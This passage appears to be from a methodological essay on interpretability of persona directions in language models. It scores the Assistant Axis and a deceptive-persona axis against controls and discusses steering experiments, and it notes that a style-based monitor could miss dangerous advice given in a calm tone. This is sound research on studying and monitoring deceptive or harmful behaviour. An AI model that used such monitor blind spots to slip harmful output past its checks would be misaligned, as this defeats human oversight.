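The researcher deletes or transplants the activation's component along PC1, then does the same along random directions, PC2 and a style direction, at strengths that disturb the model about as much. The outcome must be a change in character, measured where the behaviour can move in both directions. In *The Granularity Axis*, adding the granularity direction moved Llama's answers to everyday questions from 2.0 to 3.2 on a five-point scale of scope, while random directions and the Assistant direction did not reproduce the shift. When the model was steered the other way, 42.5% of its answers to broad policy questions were degenerate.

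If PC1 has no more effect on the behaviour than the controls, the model probably doesn't rely on it for that behaviour. In a case Reblitz-Richardson describes, transplanting only the largest component of some moral content from one request to another had 3% as much effect on refusal as transplanting the whole activation, and 5% as much effect on the model's moral judgement. With three components, the figures were 27% and 46%. These are averages over 42 pairs of requests from one research programme, but they show that the direction with the most variance can have almost no influence.

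### Scoring two persona axes

The table applies the checks to the claims that PC1 in the Assistant Axis study measures similarity to the Assistant and that PC1 of the deceptive and honest characters measures deception.

| Check | Assistant Axis | Deceptive-persona axis |
|---|---|---|
| Change the list | Partly done: similar PC1 from traits, but a different one from social roles | Partly done: several other families of characters explored |
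| Split into halves | Not reported | Not reported |
| Vary centring and scaling | Not reported beyond subtracting the mean | Not reported beyond subtracting the mean |
| Null models | Not reported | Partly done: random directions and ordinary components, for probes only |
| Length, register and norm | Not reported | Not reported |
| Independent contrast | Passed in three models, failed in Llama 3.1 70B | Partly done: the contrast uses the same characters |
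| Prediction on unseen tasks | Passed for the contrast vector, partly done for PC1 | Passed on many datasets, some of them very small |
| Intervention with controls | Partly done: steering works, but no matched controls reported | Not reported |

"Not reported" means that a result is missing, not that a check failed, and most of these gaps would take little work to fill. Lu and colleagues have published their code and plot the variance of every component, so others could estimate the eigenvalue gap, split the list and vary the scaling with existing methods. The failure in Llama 3.1 and the different PC1 from social roles are more serious because both are direct evidence against likeness to the Assistant being the main dimension of persona space in general, though neither is much evidence against the contrast vector.

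The evidence that PC1 predicts later behaviour is also weaker than it is for the contrast vector, because the correlations with later harmful answers are for the contrast vector. For PC1, Lu and colleagues report that conversations about therapy and philosophy also drift along it, while writing conversations sometimes start low and move back towards the Assistant.

For the deceptive-persona axis, the most important gap is the lack of any control for style.

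The Granularity Axis would do better than either on most rows because it used held-out roles, permutation tests, shared text, outside raters and random steering directions. But few people would conclude that social scale is the main dimension of a model's character, since the researchers built the list of roles around it. A component can pass nearly every check and still rank high because of which roles are on the list, so the procedure should start by changing the list.

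Such gaps are common in the field. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) rates four families of interpretability methods on whether their claims can be falsified, reproduced and used for prediction. None meets all three standards. Probing clearly meets only reproducibility, and attention-based explanations meet none. Barez and colleagues describe the field's standards as still evolving.

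### Is steering enough?

One could object that most of these checks are unnecessary for a direction that steers behaviour. Capping activations along the Assistant contrast vector cut harmful answers by more than half with little loss of ability. A developer who wants that result doesn't need to know whether the vector represents a character, a prose style or both.

For that narrow purpose, the objection is largely right. The developer needs evidence that the intervention works and does little damage in the situations where the model will run, and naming the direction adds nothing to that evidence. It still has to include controls. *Dead Salmons* makes the same point about judging explanations by their usefulness, because a test of usefulness without a null model can also produce a false finding.

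Reblitz-Richardson reports that steering Llama-3.1-8B along a harmfulness direction had seemed to reverse 23% of its replies between compliance and refusal. In a later test against 20 random directions of equal length, the harmfulness direction reversed none. The random directions, at their 95th percentile, reversed 61% and 83% of the close calls at two steering strengths, because they pushed the model's preferences towards zero. The number of reversed replies therefore measured general disruption more than anything about harm.

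A steering effect that passes such controls still doesn't identify a single direction. For small changes, the effect of adding a vector of a given length to the activations is proportional to its cosine with the most effective direction. The squared cosines of mutually perpendicular vectors with that direction add up to at most 1, so two such vectors can each have 71% of the maximum effect, and 25 can each have 20%. All of them would steer the behaviour, but none has to be the direction the model normally uses.

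*Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) reports a similar result in versions of Gemma and Qwen. Ready-made vectors for roles such as a sceptic change sycophancy about as well as a vector built specifically for that purpose. From the steering results alone, we could call either kind of vector "the sycophancy direction". Yet every role vector has an absolute cosine below 0.17 with the purpose-built one, so less than 3% of either vector's squared length lies along the other. The role names don't reliably indicate which vectors are similar either. In Gemma, the judge vector is closer to the peacekeeper vector than to those of the other critical roles.

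An example from *Dead Salmons* shows how an intervention can succeed without revealing the whole mechanism. A network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two internal units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. Setting A to 1 always produces an output of 1, so A seems to control the behaviour, and the same is true of B. Yet deleting A changes nothing, because B still carries the input. Testing only A would show that it can produce the behaviour but isn't needed for it. Finding the whole mechanism requires intervening on both units. A language model may similarly have several mechanisms that make it sound like an assistant.

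What a direction represents matters when someone uses it outside the situations they tested. If it represents plain prose, a monitor based on it could miss dangerous advice given in a calm, professional tone, and could flag a harmless poem. The English floor for capping fails similarly in other languages.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) sorts claims into three levels by the causal evidence they need. Probing supports claims at the lowest level, and patching supports claims at the middle level. Claims that "the model uses X to do Y" belong at the highest level, and cautious wording such as "may encode" doesn't lower a claim's level. On this scale, PCA on role vectors would presumably support a claim at the lowest level, and steering would support one at the middle level. The claim that a model organises its characters by their likeness to the Assistant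 would need evidence at the highest level.

An experiment can better identify what a direction represents when the researcher predicts what should stay the same as well as what should change. Suppose a researcher steers the blackmailer who writes like an accountant and the devoted helper who speaks in verse towards the Assistant end. If the direction represents the Assistant's character, the blackmailer should stop making threats but keep the dry prose, and the helper should change little. If it represents plain writing, the helper should stop speaking in verse and the blackmailer should keep making threats.
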